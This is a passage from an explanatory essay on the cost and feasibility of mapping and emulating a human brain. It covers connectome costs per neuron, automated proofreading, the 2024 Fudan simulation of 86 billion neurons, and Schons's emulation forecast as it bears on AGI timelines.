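Biologists spent about $16,500 per neuron to map the worm in the 1980s. Recent projects on small animals have brought this down to about $100, a 165-fold drop. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so the price would have to fall much further:

| Cost per neuron | Cost of a human connectome |
|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $8.6 trillion |
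| $1 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $860 million |

The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since 1986. If that continued, it would reach $1 in the late 2050s and one cent in the early 2090s, but both the starting point and the trend are uncertain. Mammalian neurons are larger and more branched than a fly's, and Schons estimates that correcting the software's errors costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that rate, correcting the errors for a whole human brain would cost $86 trillion.

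The price might also drop suddenly, because most of it is for human labour. Checking a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2025 Google introduced PATHFINDER, a program that reduces this work about 80-fold by learning what real neurons look like. Even at half an hour per neuron, checking a human brain would take more than 20 million people working full-time for a year, so the checking has to become almost entirely automatic. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, hopes to help by marking each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart by colour.

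If these methods work, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could cost about $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, or slightly more than $1 per neuron, and that later ones would cost tens of billions.

### Eighty-six billion simulated neurons

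In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons calls the simulation the closest thing yet to a true model of the human brain. It ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed, so the five minutes or so of brain time it covered would have taken about ten hours.

Nobody has mapped a human connectome, so the researchers estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of their own brains. MRI can show the main bundles of fibres between regions, but not which neuron connects to which. To fit the model into the computer, they also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The model therefore lacked any information that the scanned person's brain stored in the connections between individual neurons.

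The simulation shows that computers can run as many simple neurons as a human brain has. It ran slowly mainly because the processors spent time exchanging messages, and faster links between them would help. But a faster machine would still use connections that the researchers had guessed. IBM's even larger simulation of 2012 had already shown that a huge number of neurons is not enough.

### Schons's forecast and the doubts

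In 2023 Schons thought emulating a human brain was absurd. After a year of research and conversations with more than 50 scientists, he now considers it likely within the next few decades. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young zebrafish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions.

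He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, moving it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The schedule also depends on success with a small animal. Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years is a reason for caution about plans that start with small brains and scale up.

His plan to combine data from many individuals would produce a generic brain without any particular person's memories. That could be enough for human-level AI, but the combined brain might not work properly, for the same reason that averaging healthy model neurons can produce a faulty one. It would also need to learn as a person does, and researchers know much less about how synapses change over days and weeks than about how they pass on a single signal.

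AI may speed up some of this work, as it already has with tracing neurons. Schons doubts it will speed up the whole schedule as much, because scientists still have to keep animals, prepare tissue and wait for chemical reactions. They may also discover that a model needs hundreds of kinds of molecular measurement rather than a few.

Premise 3, that the necessary neuroscience is far off and advances slowly, therefore counts against the copying route, at least for the next 15 years or so. For most neurons and synapses, nobody has the measurements that a working copy would need. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is close to 2050, the median date that the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious panel gave for AGI.
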